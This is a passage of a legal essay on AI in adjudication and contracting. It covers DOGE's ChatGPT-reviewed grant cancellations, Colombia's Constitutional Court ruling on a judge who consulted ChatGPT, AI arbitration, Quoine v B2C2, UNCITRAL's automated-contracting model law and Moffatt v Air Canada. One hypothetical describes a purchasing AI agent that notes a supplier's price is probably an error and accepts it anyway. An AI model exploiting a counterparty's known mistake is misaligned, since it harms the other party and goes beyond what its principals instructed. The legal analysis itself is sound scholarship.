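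The NEH's cancellations look very weak by this standard. Fox and Cavanaugh did not look at the applications, and they sent recipients standard notices that did not discuss their projects. But McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations met the standard. The Supreme Court had suggested in two emergency orders in 2025 that such claims about cancelled grants might belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and the claimants had already won everything they could get on the other grounds. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether an agency can satisfy the duty to give reasons with an explanation that a chatbot wrote.

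Scholars disagree about this. Cary Coglianese, who with David Lehr doubted that using an algorithm amounts to delegation, argues that agencies may use AI under existing doctrine if humans set its aims and courts can review the record. An agency could then justify a model by explaining its purpose, its data and how well it performed in tests, even if nobody can trace each step of a particular output. This is reasonable for predictions, because the agency can compare them with what later happened. The DOGE team would not have met even this standard, because it never defined what ChatGPT was supposed to look for and ignored the only available check on the answers, the ratings by the NEH's staff.

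Frank Pasquale, another American legal scholar, disagrees, arguing that machine-written reasons do not count as reasons. His example is Nevada's system for unemployment appeals. In 2024 the state's employment agency arranged for Google to supply software that drafts a ruling from the transcript of an appeal hearing, which a human referee then checks.

Suppose a woman in Nevada says she left her job because her employer had stopped giving her shifts. The software drafts a refusal stating that her testimony was inconsistent, and the referee signs it. If the referee had not formed that view, the sentence describes a judgement that nobody made. She may still lose in court, because American courts generally accept an agency's findings of fact if there is reasonable evidence for them. Her complaint stands even if the software accurately predicted what most referees would have decided, because she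 was entitled to have this referee consider whether to believe her.

But officials have long signed text that other people wrote, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1936 that assistants could analyse the evidence. If the referee listened to the woman, disbelieved her and then checked that the draft recorded this accurately, the reasons are the referee's, even if another person or an AI system wrote the draft. Pasquale's position is right about text that nobody has adopted, but too broad if it covers every draft. It is hard to tell whether an official has adopted a draft, especially as, in experiments, even trained reviewers have missed errors in a computer's suggestions.

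Nevada could require its referees to record the outcome and their main findings before the software shows them a draft. This would take a few minutes in each case and would give a court a dated record of what the referee had concluded, so nobody would need to question the referee about it later.

McMahon compared the government to lawyers who file documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. Those lawyers could also blame ChatGPT, she wrote, but most have accepted their punishment. The English High Court took the same view of responsibility in *Ayinde* (2025). It held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against reliable sources, and warned that those who do not may face contempt proceedings. Fictitious authorities came before an English court again in 2026, in an extradition case handled by the Crown Prosecution Service.

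An invented case is easier to expose than an unread explanation, because an opponent can look it up and find that it does not exist. The lawyer is also easier to hold responsible. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, so a judge can sanction them for failing to check without proving what they were thinking. An agency official's signature carries no such general guarantee, and courts usually presume that the official did the job properly. If Congress had given officials' signatures the same meaning, McDonald would have been accountable for letting other people type his name under notices whose grounds he had not checked.

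## A judge who consulted ChatGPT: Colombia's Constitutional Court

On 30 January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, signed a ruling that included four questions he had asked ChatGPT and its answers. Unlike the American officials who cancelled the humanities grants, he disclosed his use of the chatbot. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* names him as Juan Manuel Padilla and describes the ruling as the country's first to be written with AI.

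The case was about a five-year-old boy with autism. His mother, whom the courts call Blanca, lived in extreme poverty. She brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, to make their health insurer stop charging fees for his treatment and pay for his transport to therapy. A first judge ruled for her in December 2022, the insurer appealed, and Padilla upheld the ruling.

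Padilla asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant a tutela in such cases, whether the fee was a barrier to healthcare, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. The answers supported Blanca. Padilla wrote that he was using them to "extend the arguments" for his decision and to save drafting time. He also wrote that he had checked the information and that the software did not replace the judge.

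Two members of the Constitutional Court and the national ombudsman's office pressed for a review because no Colombian law covered AI in court rulings. The court published the resulting ruling, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), 18 months after Padilla's decision.

### Whether the judge had been replaced

People in Colombia have a right to a judge designated in advance by law. The Constitutional Court held that this judge must be human, partly because the constitution requires senior judges to be lawyers and Colombian citizens by birth. A ruling made by AI without a judge's own assessment is therefore invalid, however simple the case. A judge also breaches the right by using AI instead of their own reasoning to interpret the facts, weigh the evidence or justify the result.

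Under this test, ChatGPT had not replaced Padilla, because he had finished reasoning before he turned to it. In his ruling, he first stated his view, then set out the constitutional rules and a 2016 precedent about another autistic child, and concluded that the fees kept Blanca's son from healthcare. The questions to ChatGPT came after that conclusion. Padilla also testified under oath that he had already decided.

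This is weak evidence of when he formed his view. A judge chooses the order of paragraphs in a ruling, and one who consulted ChatGPT first could have written the same document. Padilla's testimony about his own thinking was also hard to contradict, like the tax officer's in *Pintarich*.

A better reason to uphold the ruling is that ChatGPT's answers made no difference to it. The first judge had reached the same result without ChatGPT, and the 2016 precedent had ordered the same relief, free treatment and transport. Without the four answers, the ruling's remaining reasons would still support the outcome. Anyone can test this by reading the ruling, without knowing what the judge was thinking. The test would not catch a judge who took the outcome from a chatbot and then found conventional reasons for it, but the parties would at least have reasons they could check.

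The judges nevertheless found that Padilla had misused the tool. ChatGPT's answer cited Law 1753 of 2015 as the source of the exemption, but that law is a national development plan and does not regulate it. Padilla copied the error into his ruling, so his check had missed it. He also should not have asked whether judges should grant a tutela, because a judge may not ask a general chatbot how to resolve a case. Asking what autism is, or where to look for case law, is acceptable if the judge checks the answer.

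Padilla had printed his questions and the answers in full, but the Corte Constitucional called this disclosure only partial. In March 2024 three members of its staff had repeated his questions from separate accounts. One used his exact words, one added that the user was a Colombian labour judge, and one claimed to be a law student. His first question had produced a confident "yes" in 2023, but the same words now produced the answer that the rules vary from country to country. Because more than a year had passed, the experiment cannot separate the effects of chance, software changes and the added context. But it shows that the parties can learn little from a transcript about how reliable an answer is.

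The staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. It said it could not, which the judges took as a sign that the tool "knows its limitations". The answer is weak evidence of this, because ChatGPT's statements about itself are no more reliable than its statement about Law 1753.

### What Colombian judges must now do

The insurer had agreed to waive the fees for Blanca's son but had not told the clinics, and the Corte Constitucional ordered it to make sure they stopped charging. The court also ordered the insurer to pay for transport to all his medical care, not only to therapy. Padilla received criticism but no penalty, and the judges described his conduct as innovative and honest.

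The Constitutional Court laid down 12 principles for every court in the country. A judge who uses AI must tell the parties, explain why the tool was needed and how it works, and show where its output appears in the ruling, so that the parties can contest it. The judge must also understand the tool, verify its output and protect personal data. Courts may use AI to help with administration, case-law searches, and correcting or summarising texts, provided that a person checks the result.

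In *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* (2026), the Italian legal scholar Mario Losano asks whether the judge who signs an AI-written ruling or the maker of the program is responsible for its errors. Colombia holds the judge responsible. The Constitutional Court had ordered the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which runs the courts, to issue guidelines, and the Council's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) attributes any decision in which AI was used to the judicial officer.

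Court staff needed the guidelines, since about 30% of those who responded to a July 2024 survey had used AI at work, mostly commercial and free tools. In the guidelines, the Higher Council of the Judiciary tells staff to avoid free chatbots and not to pass off generated text as their own. They may not use AI to weigh evidence, or decide a case "based exclusively" on its answers. With special care, they may use it to summarise testimony, simulate possible rulings and help decide repetitive cases. The word "exclusively" leaves a gap, because a judge who reads a simulated ruling, finds it convincing and signs something similar has not relied exclusively on the software. The word "solely" leaves a similar gap in European data protection law.

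China's Supreme People's Court issued comparable guidance in December 2022. Judges may treat AI output only as a reference, they remain responsible for the ruling, and AI may not replace them however advanced it becomes. The Corte Constitucional was less categorical and expected courts to reconsider its guidance as law and technology develop. The EU's AI Act classes software that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, and Italy's 2025 AI law reserves those tasks for the judge.

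Two later Colombian cases show how the duties work in practice. In *STC17832-2025* (2025), the country's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia) considered a woman's attempt to collect a debt. A lower court had closed her case as abandoned, relying on quotations attributed to two real Supreme Court rulings that did not contain them. The Supreme Court set the decision aside and gave the lower court 48 hours to decide again. It made no finding that anyone had used AI, because it held that the duty to verify sources applies however a judge writes a ruling. Comparing the quotations with the published rulings was enough to establish the error, so the woman did not have to prove how the judge had written the decision.

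In the other case, a man was on trial for sexual offences against a child. Before closing arguments, his lawyer found a draft judgment in the digital case file that sentenced the man to 18 years in prison. The trial court explained that an employee had uploaded the draft by mistake and that the judge was going to add the closing arguments to it. But according to the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STP21973-2025* (2025), the draft already assessed the evidence and found him guilty. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the draft showed signs of AI use and that the man won protection of his right to an impartial trial.

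Here the reasoning was written before the defence had finished speaking. This would have been just as unfair if an employee had written all of it.

### Whether a machine cannot judge or should not

Many objections to AI judges are about errors, such as ChatGPT citing the wrong statute. Those objections are weakening because today's models are far more capable than the free version Padilla used. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) expects AI to become more accurate than many human decision-makers but argues that humans should still do the judging.

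The argument draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and commit to a conclusion despite uncertainty. It also draws on Ronald Dworkin's view that a judge must be able to say sincerely that a ruling is their best view of what justice requires, and on Jürgen Habermas's view that legitimate decisions come from people exchanging reasons. On this last view, the state should not force someone to pay until a human has considered and answered that person's arguments. Meliniotis adds that a judge who signs a ruling is responsible for it, because the judge can be criticised for it and can act differently next time.

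The obvious reply is that people who go to court want a correct, prompt decision that they can appeal, and that it should not matter whether software makes it. England already applies this thinking to one small task. When a defendant in an online money claim admits the debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider. However, the algorithm does not have to decide whom to believe, because the debtor has already admitted owing the money.

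Meliniotis answers that people accept losing more readily when they think the decision-maker listened to them, and cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler. This argument supports human judges only as long as people feel that software cannot listen. A system that replied to each of Blanca's points in detail might leave her more satisfied than a judge with hundreds of files and little time.

The argument from practical wisdom is about what machines can do, so it weakens as they improve. If a system reliably identified the facts that experienced judges consider decisive, a losing party would gain little from hearing that the system had only matched patterns. The argument from responsibility does not depend on ability, because nobody can discipline a program or remove it from office in disgrace, even if its rulings are excellent. This shows that a program should not hold a judge's power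 on its own, but it could still reach a sound judgement.

A legislature could respond by making a person responsible for the program's decisions, as Australia has done for its agencies. Meliniotis calls this a legal fiction, because that person did not make the decision. But human judges' responsibility is limited too. They are generally immune from damages claims, and parties to an arbitration can agree that the arbitrator need not give reasons. Meliniotis accepts both points, and the second weakens the argument from Habermas. If an award without reasons can be enforced, a decision can bind the parties without answering their arguments. The remaining requirement is that a responsible person made the decision, which is close to the mental element in *Pintarich*.

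The Colombian judges relied more on law than on philosophy. Their constitution and statutes give judicial power to people. A country can in principle amend both, but the judges predicted that a machine judge would cause unsolvable constitutional problems.

Meliniotis is more worried about AI that assists judges than about AI that replaces them. If software summarises the case and picks out the issues, its choices shape how the judge sees the dispute, and the judge may end up merely publishing its work. Meliniotis would allow AI to do clerical tasks and to help express conclusions a judge has already reached. Padilla's use might just qualify, if he told the truth about when he consulted ChatGPT, but summarising testimony, which Colombia permits, would not. The limit is strict, since judges have long relied on clerks' summaries. It makes more sense when the judge will not also read the testimony,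 because the judge could not then see what the summary left out.

### Arbitrators that parties choose

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts enforce the award with only limited review. The parties' consent might therefore justify a role for AI that would be unacceptable in a public court.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. As Meliniotis describes it, the parties submit their claims and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties confirm that the summary is accurate. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues it. JAMS, a competing provider, has been more cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators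 Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that JAMS offers AI transcription and has issued guidelines for cases that involve AI systems.

A Colombian court could not work as the AAA does, because the software produces the reasoning before the human does. But the AAA's parties know about the software from the start and can correct its summary, whereas Blanca and the insurer learned about ChatGPT from the ruling. The AAA's process is weakest at the last step, because the parties cannot tell how carefully the arbitrator examined the draft. An arbitrator could record a provisional conclusion before opening the draft, and Nevada's benefits referees could do the same with their machine-written rulings.

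John LaPaglia brought a claim against Valve, the company behind the Steam games store, before a human AAA arbitrator and lost. In April 2025, he asked a federal court in California to cancel the award (LaPaglia, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*). According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, he alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. LaPaglia said he had never agreed to this. The arbitrator had issued the 29-page award within 15 days of the final written arguments, over the winter holidays. He had allegedly mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip.

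None of this proves much, because an experienced arbitrator can write 29 pages in two weeks. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes another argument from the petition. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI wrote a paragraph of the award, and it answered that the style suggested AI. That answer is no better as evidence than ChatGPT's answer about whether it is fit to judge. LaPaglia's more serious allegation was that the award relied on facts about the games market that were not in the record and that neither side had argued. If true, this would be unfair to him whether the facts came from a chatbot, a search engine or the arbitrator's memory.

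In December 2025 the federal court dismissed the petition because it lacked jurisdiction. Bloomberg Government explains that the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 required for a dispute between citizens of different states. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) reports that the court did not consider the claims about AI. The case therefore did not settle whether, under American law, an arbitrator who hands the reasoning to a chatbot has exceeded their powers.

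Some firms may want to go further and agree to be bound by software with no human arbitrator. Meliniotis found no reported English case on such a clause and doubts that a court would enforce the result. Under the Arbitration Act 1996 an arbitrator's authority is personal, so the output would probably not count as an award. It might instead be an expert's determination, which courts review even less, but those rulings assume a human professional. The firms' best argument would be that they had simply made a contract, like one that ties interest to the Bank of England's base rate. Meliniotis replies that a base rate is a fact anyone can look up, whereas the software would decide who was right.

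That distinction is sound, but it does not explain why two well-advised companies should not be allowed to take the risk. Either could give up its claim for nothing, and both could agree in advance to be bound by an arbitrator who gives no reasons. The objection is stronger for consumers, who often accept arbitration by clicking on terms they have not read. It is also stronger if the contract leaves a court no way to check for fraud or an obvious malfunction.

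Meliniotis would let courts enforce a settlement that the parties sign after seeing the software's answer. Under existing law, companies can therefore use AI to resolve a dispute, but either one can refuse to sign if it dislikes the answer.

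## Contracts made by trading programs: Quoine v B2C2

Companies that trade through software often give up the chance to refuse a deal, because their programs offer, accept and pay within milliseconds and people at the company learn about the contract afterwards. If the terms turn out to be absurd, courts normally ask what each side knew when it made the contract. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court had to answer that question about contracts that two firms' programs had made in the middle of the night.

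### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange where people traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, continuously offering to buy and sell so that other users could find someone to trade with. A program set Quoine's prices using those on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost its access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off.

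Over the next six days, other users' trades used up most of the existing orders. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), two users, a firm called Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April, Quoine's software valued their positions using the few orders that remained and calculated that they might be unable to repay. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price on offer.

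That price came from B2C2, a market maker that traded on 15 exchanges. B2C2's program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange, and it could not run without a starting price. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of it, had therefore included a fallback. When there were too few orders, the program would offer ether at 10 bitcoins each, compared with a going rate of about 0.04.

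Suppose Quoine's software needed to buy one ether to repay part of Pulsar's loan. A few days earlier, that would have cost about 0.04 bitcoin. Now, after the software had gone through the lower-priced sell orders, the cheapest one left was B2C2's, at 9.99999 bitcoins. The software accepted it, and Pulsar paid that price. B2C2 would normally have had to sell about 250 ether to earn as much.

The programs made 13 such trades, in which B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoins. At the going rate, the ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoins. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoins in its account, but Quoine's software sold some 3,000 on its behalf because Quoine had not built in a check that the customer could cover a sale.

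The next day Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoins back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms said that a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this was not part of its agreement with B2C2. At the trial, Quoine offered evidence that Nasdaq, the London Stock Exchange and several cryptocurrency exchanges could cancel clearly erroneous trades. The judge excluded this evidence as irrelevant, because those exchanges had written the power into their rules and Quoine had not (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019).

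Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were not binding contracts, because its customers, Pulsar and Tomita, had entered into them by mistake. Quoine was not a party to those contracts, but the appeal judges assumed that it could rely on its customers' mistake.

### Contracts that nobody knew about

Nobody at B2C2 or Pulsar had considered the price, or even knew that a sale was taking place. Under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, an official in that position would have made no decision. But the Singapore Court of Appeal held that a contract was formed as soon as one program accepted the other's offer. It relied on a 2007 English case about software that sold insurance. The insurers had set their criteria in advance, and the software issued policies without consulting them. The English court held that an insurer was bound by a policy even while unaware that the policy existed.

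Contract law can accept this more easily than public law can, because it generally judges an agreement by what the parties communicated, not what they privately thought. Justice Kerr's dissent in *Pintarich* took a similar approach. The traders had also chosen to deal through programs, whereas Pintarich had no say in how the tax office used its power.

Some legislatures have expressly provided that a contract made by programs can be valid without human review. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. In their commentary, the drafters anticipated programs that would act autonomously. Section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act, which Parliament added in 2011, prevents a court from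 holding a contract invalid solely because no human reviewed the programs' actions or the resulting contract. It applies whether a program deals with a person or with another program.

These provisions remove only the objection that no human was involved. A party can still argue that the contract is invalid for another reason, such as fraud or mistake. The American statute's special rule on mistakes mainly helps an individual who makes an error while dealing with a program, such as a shopper who orders 100 shirts instead of 10 and gets no chance to correct the order. The rule would not help a trader like Pulsar, because software acted for both sides.

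### What the other side knew

Suppose a seller means to quote a price per piece but writes "per pound", and a buyer who knows the market notices the mistake and accepts. A court will not hold the seller to that price, because the buyer knew the seller did not intend it. If the buyer had no reason to notice the mistake, the contract stands, because otherwise anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming to have made an error that the other party could not have seen.

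Lawyers call this unilateral mistake, and Singapore law has two versions of it. At common law, the contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. Equity, a body of rules judges developed to soften the common law, also applies where the other side did not know of the mistake but a reasonable person would have. The other side must also have behaved unconscionably, and the contract is only voidable, which means it stands until the mistaken party has it set aside.

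At common law, the mistake must be about what the parties agreed, not merely about the surrounding facts. In an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer refused to pay for oats because he had thought they were old, but they were new. The farmer had to know that the trainer thought the farmer was promising old oats, and not just that the trainer believed the oats were old.

These rules were hard to apply to B2C2 because its program had no knowledge in the ordinary sense, and the disputed trades took place late in the evening, when no staff were watching. Only its two founders monitored trades, between 8 am and 6 pm London winter time. The trial judge therefore looked at what Boonen had known when he wrote the program. On appeal, four of the five judges broadly agreed with this approach.

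They reasoned that because the program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, a court could trace a trade back to the instruction that produced it and ask why the programmer wrote that instruction. But the majority also considered knowledge gained after the program was written, up to the moment of the contract, and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise someone could discover a fault after writing a program, leave it running to exploit the fault, and keep the profits.

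Two academic critics of the trial judgment, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that nobody has made yet. The majority replied that the programmer need not foresee the precise mistake. The judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

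### Why B2C2 won

The majority accepted the trial judge's findings about Boonen. He included the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. He first set it much higher, then reduced it to 50 bitcoins and later to 10. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely, and he did not consider how the exchange treated people who traded with borrowed money. To know about this mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

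The majority also held that there had been no mistake about the terms. Each program had arrived at the price exactly as its designers intended. Pulsar had instead wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, a mistake like the trainer's about the age of the oats. The absence of a mistake about the terms would alone have defeated Quoine's argument at common law.

Quoine's best evidence was an email that Boonen sent at 6.15 the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". It showed that he recognised the problem almost as soon as he saw the trades. The majority answered that the contracts already existed by then, and that a man who had designed his program to exploit such a fault would hardly have reacted this way.

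Quoine was therefore liable for cancelling the trades. The courts left the amount of damages for a later hearing. The trial judge refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoins, because their price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### "Outworkers, not overlords"

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, a former justice of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that the mistake was not about a term, so Quoine could not rely on the common law. But he thought courts could adapt equity to cases where no human had been present. In his view, a court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades and the state of the market. He thought any such trader would have realised that something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2 did when it looked at the trades.

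Mance thought it almost impossible for a claimant to win under the majority's question. Boonen could imagine an extraordinary event in which someone would willingly pay 10 bitcoins for an ether, so he could never be sure that every buyer at that price was mistaken. But no such event had happened on 19 April, and B2C2 could have confirmed this immediately through its connections to 15 exchanges. The majority's approach leaves out market conditions at the time of the sale, which are usually the best evidence of whether a human buyer or seller noticed a mistake.

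The majority rejected this kind of test as "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen a way of trading in which nobody checked the terms before each trade, and the majority thought a court should not add such a check afterwards. In its view, the traders had agreed, by using programs, to abide by whatever those programs did, at least within their programmed limits. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and thought that nobody agrees to be bound by an obvious breakdown.

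Mance's test gives firms a better incentive. Under the majority's approach, a firm that has someone monitor its program overnight may learn of a mistake in time to lose the bargain, while a firm that leaves the program unmonitored keeps it. The rule that deliberate blindness counts as knowledge would apply to a firm that avoided monitoring so as not to learn of mistakes, but not to one that simply had no staff working overnight.

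The majority's better argument is about certainty. A price 250 times too high is easy to recognise as a mistake, but a price three times too high might reflect a real panic. Reversing a trade can also harm other people. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine acted, and in a busier market it might have sold them all. Mance would have protected innocent buyers, and nobody argued that these sales prevented a reversal, but other cases will be harder. An exchange can avoid much of this difficulty with a rule that cancels trades too far from the market price.

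### When nobody wrote the strategy

The majority's approach suits a deterministic program like B2C2's because Boonen had decided how it would respond to every situation before it started trading, and a court could ask him for his reasons. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose a restaurant chain uses an AI agent to buy olive oil. A supplier's system offers 10,000 litres at €0.80 a litre instead of €8, because of a misplaced decimal point. The chain's agent compares the offer with market reports, records that the price is probably an error, and accepts within a second. A human buyer who did this could not hold the supplier to the price, because the buyer knew about the mistake.

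The people who trained the agent's model had never heard of this supplier, and the chain's staff had told the agent only to buy good oil cheaply. Nobody had instructed it to exploit pricing errors. A court that looked only for a programmer's knowledge of the error would therefore find none, and the chain would get €80,000 worth of oil for €8,000.

A court could look instead at what the deployer, the restaurant chain, knew. The majority had already treated the knowledge of the person running a program as relevant. This approach would work if an employee read the agent's note before the agent accepted, or if staff had seen it exploit earlier errors and left it running. It would fail the first time the agent exploited an error if no employee had read the note.

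In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make an argument that would also cover the first occasion. They point out that a court deciding whether someone should have foreseen a harm considers the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, so a deployer who knows that agents can behave unpredictably cannot use that as an excuse. The majority in Singapore similarly considered the type of mistake. But the argument would go too far if applied to mistakes in contracts. Every firm with a buying agent can foresee that some supplier will one day misprice something, but that does not mean the firm should have recognised a particular price as an error. The argument fits disputes about safeguards better, such as the lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents.

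Under Mance's test, the court would ask whether a reasonable buyer who saw the offer and the market would have recognised the error. In the olive oil case, such a buyer clearly would have, and the court would not need to understand how the model works. It is harder to say how much the reasonable buyer should be assumed to know. If the agent detected a subtler error by comparing 500 market reports, a reasonable human might have missed it, and the chain could keep a bargain that its agent had recognised as a mistake.

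A court could also treat the agent's records as the chain's own knowledge, much as it attributes a director's knowledge to a company. The agent made its note before accepting the offer, so the court would not have to rely on anyone's memory. But a model's written reasoning does not always describe what produced its output. An agent may also have stored the market price and the offer without comparing them, in which case it would not have detected a mistake. This approach would also let a firm protect itself by keeping no records.

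The best approach is probably for the court to ask Mance's question about what a reasonable buyer would have realised, but to base the answer on the information the agent actually used. The system's logs would be evidence of what that information was. If the chain had deleted them, the court could presume that they would have shown the mistake. The chain would be in much the same position as a competitor that employs a human buyer. The supplier would still bear the cost of an error that nobody could reasonably have noticed.

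### A United Nations model law

The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for legislatures to enact. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the official guide that one of the law's main provisions avoids the word "decision" so as not to imply that software has a will of its own.

Like the American and Australian statutes, the Model Law bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. It also applies this rule to a program's actions under an existing contract, such as rejecting an insurance claim.

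Article 7 covers how to determine whose act an automated action is. The parties can agree on a procedure for this. If they have not, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, which may depend on who controlled it and who benefited. An unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution, so the restaurant chain could not claim that its agent, rather than the chain itself, had bought the oil. Article 7 does not determine who is liable for the consequences, which is a separate question both in contract disputes and when a chatbot misleads a customer.

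It also does not settle whose knowledge counts. The drafters considered a rule on state of mind, and one suggestion was to determine this from how people had designed the system and put it into operation, which is close to the majority's approach in *Quoine*. They left the matter to judges because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much.

Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, prevents one party from relying on an unexpected action by the other's system. It applies if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action, and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it. If the supplier could not reasonably have expected its system to offer oil at €0.80, the chain could not hold it to that price, because any competent buyer should have known that the supplier did not expect such an offer. Unlike equity in Singapore, Article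 8 would not require the supplier to prove that the chain had behaved badly.

But Article 8 might not have changed the result in *Quoine*. B2C2 could argue that anyone who lets software buy at the best available price should expect a bad price when few people are selling. The second condition is even less certain because, according to UNCITRAL, it depends on what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. B2C2 wins if that person is off duty at midnight, as its founders were, but Quoine wins if the person is looking at the trade. Judges would still have to choose between the majority's view and Mance's.

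A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, published a model law on digital trade in 2025. It covers automated contracting, according to CILJ, and one of its aims is to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

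Article 8 and ordinary contract law both let businesses agree on their own rules without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts proposals for law reform, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) was still a working draft of standard terms for firms in May 2026. The restaurant chain and its supplier could agree, for example, that a price more than 50% below the previous order binds neither of them until a person on each side confirms it. Most orders would still go through in a second, and the supplier would have a final chance to reject an unusually low price, which Quoine's customers had given up.

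## Firms that answer for their software: Air Canada and Workday

Two firms that trade through software can agree in advance who will bear the cost of a mistake, but a traveller who types a question into an airline's website cannot. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in Ontario that day, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family.

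### A refund that the airline did not offer

The chatbot answered that someone who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to another page of Air Canada's website, which stated that the airline did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

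Moffatt brought a claim in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission".

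The case's famous argument was therefore the tribunal's interpretation of something Air Canada had asserted without support. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because a company is generally liable for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work. Rivers answered more simply that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

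Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of carelessly giving someone false or misleading information. This required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care. On carelessness, Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. It pointed to the linked page but did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another.

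Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and Rivers's calculation of the reduced fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Rivers made two C$10 errors, one in adding up the ticket prices and one in adding up a reduced fare. Both lowered the award, and the difference should have been C$670.88.

The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The decision also leaves open how much testing is enough, which Rivers did not have to decide because Air Canada offered no evidence of any. Suppose an airline tests its chatbot against its fare rules every night, corrects mistakes within hours, and the chatbot still gives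 one wrong answer in 100,000. The airline may have taken reasonable care, in which case the customer who received that answer would lose.

### What the same claim would have been worth to Pintarich

Moffatt could rely on an automated statement, but Joseph Pintarich could not hold the Australian tax office to its letter, mainly because they brought different claims. Pintarich needed a decision to waive the interest he owed, so the court asked whether an official had made that decision. Moffatt needed only a careless statement, and nobody asked whether anyone at Air Canada had concluded that passengers could apply after travelling.

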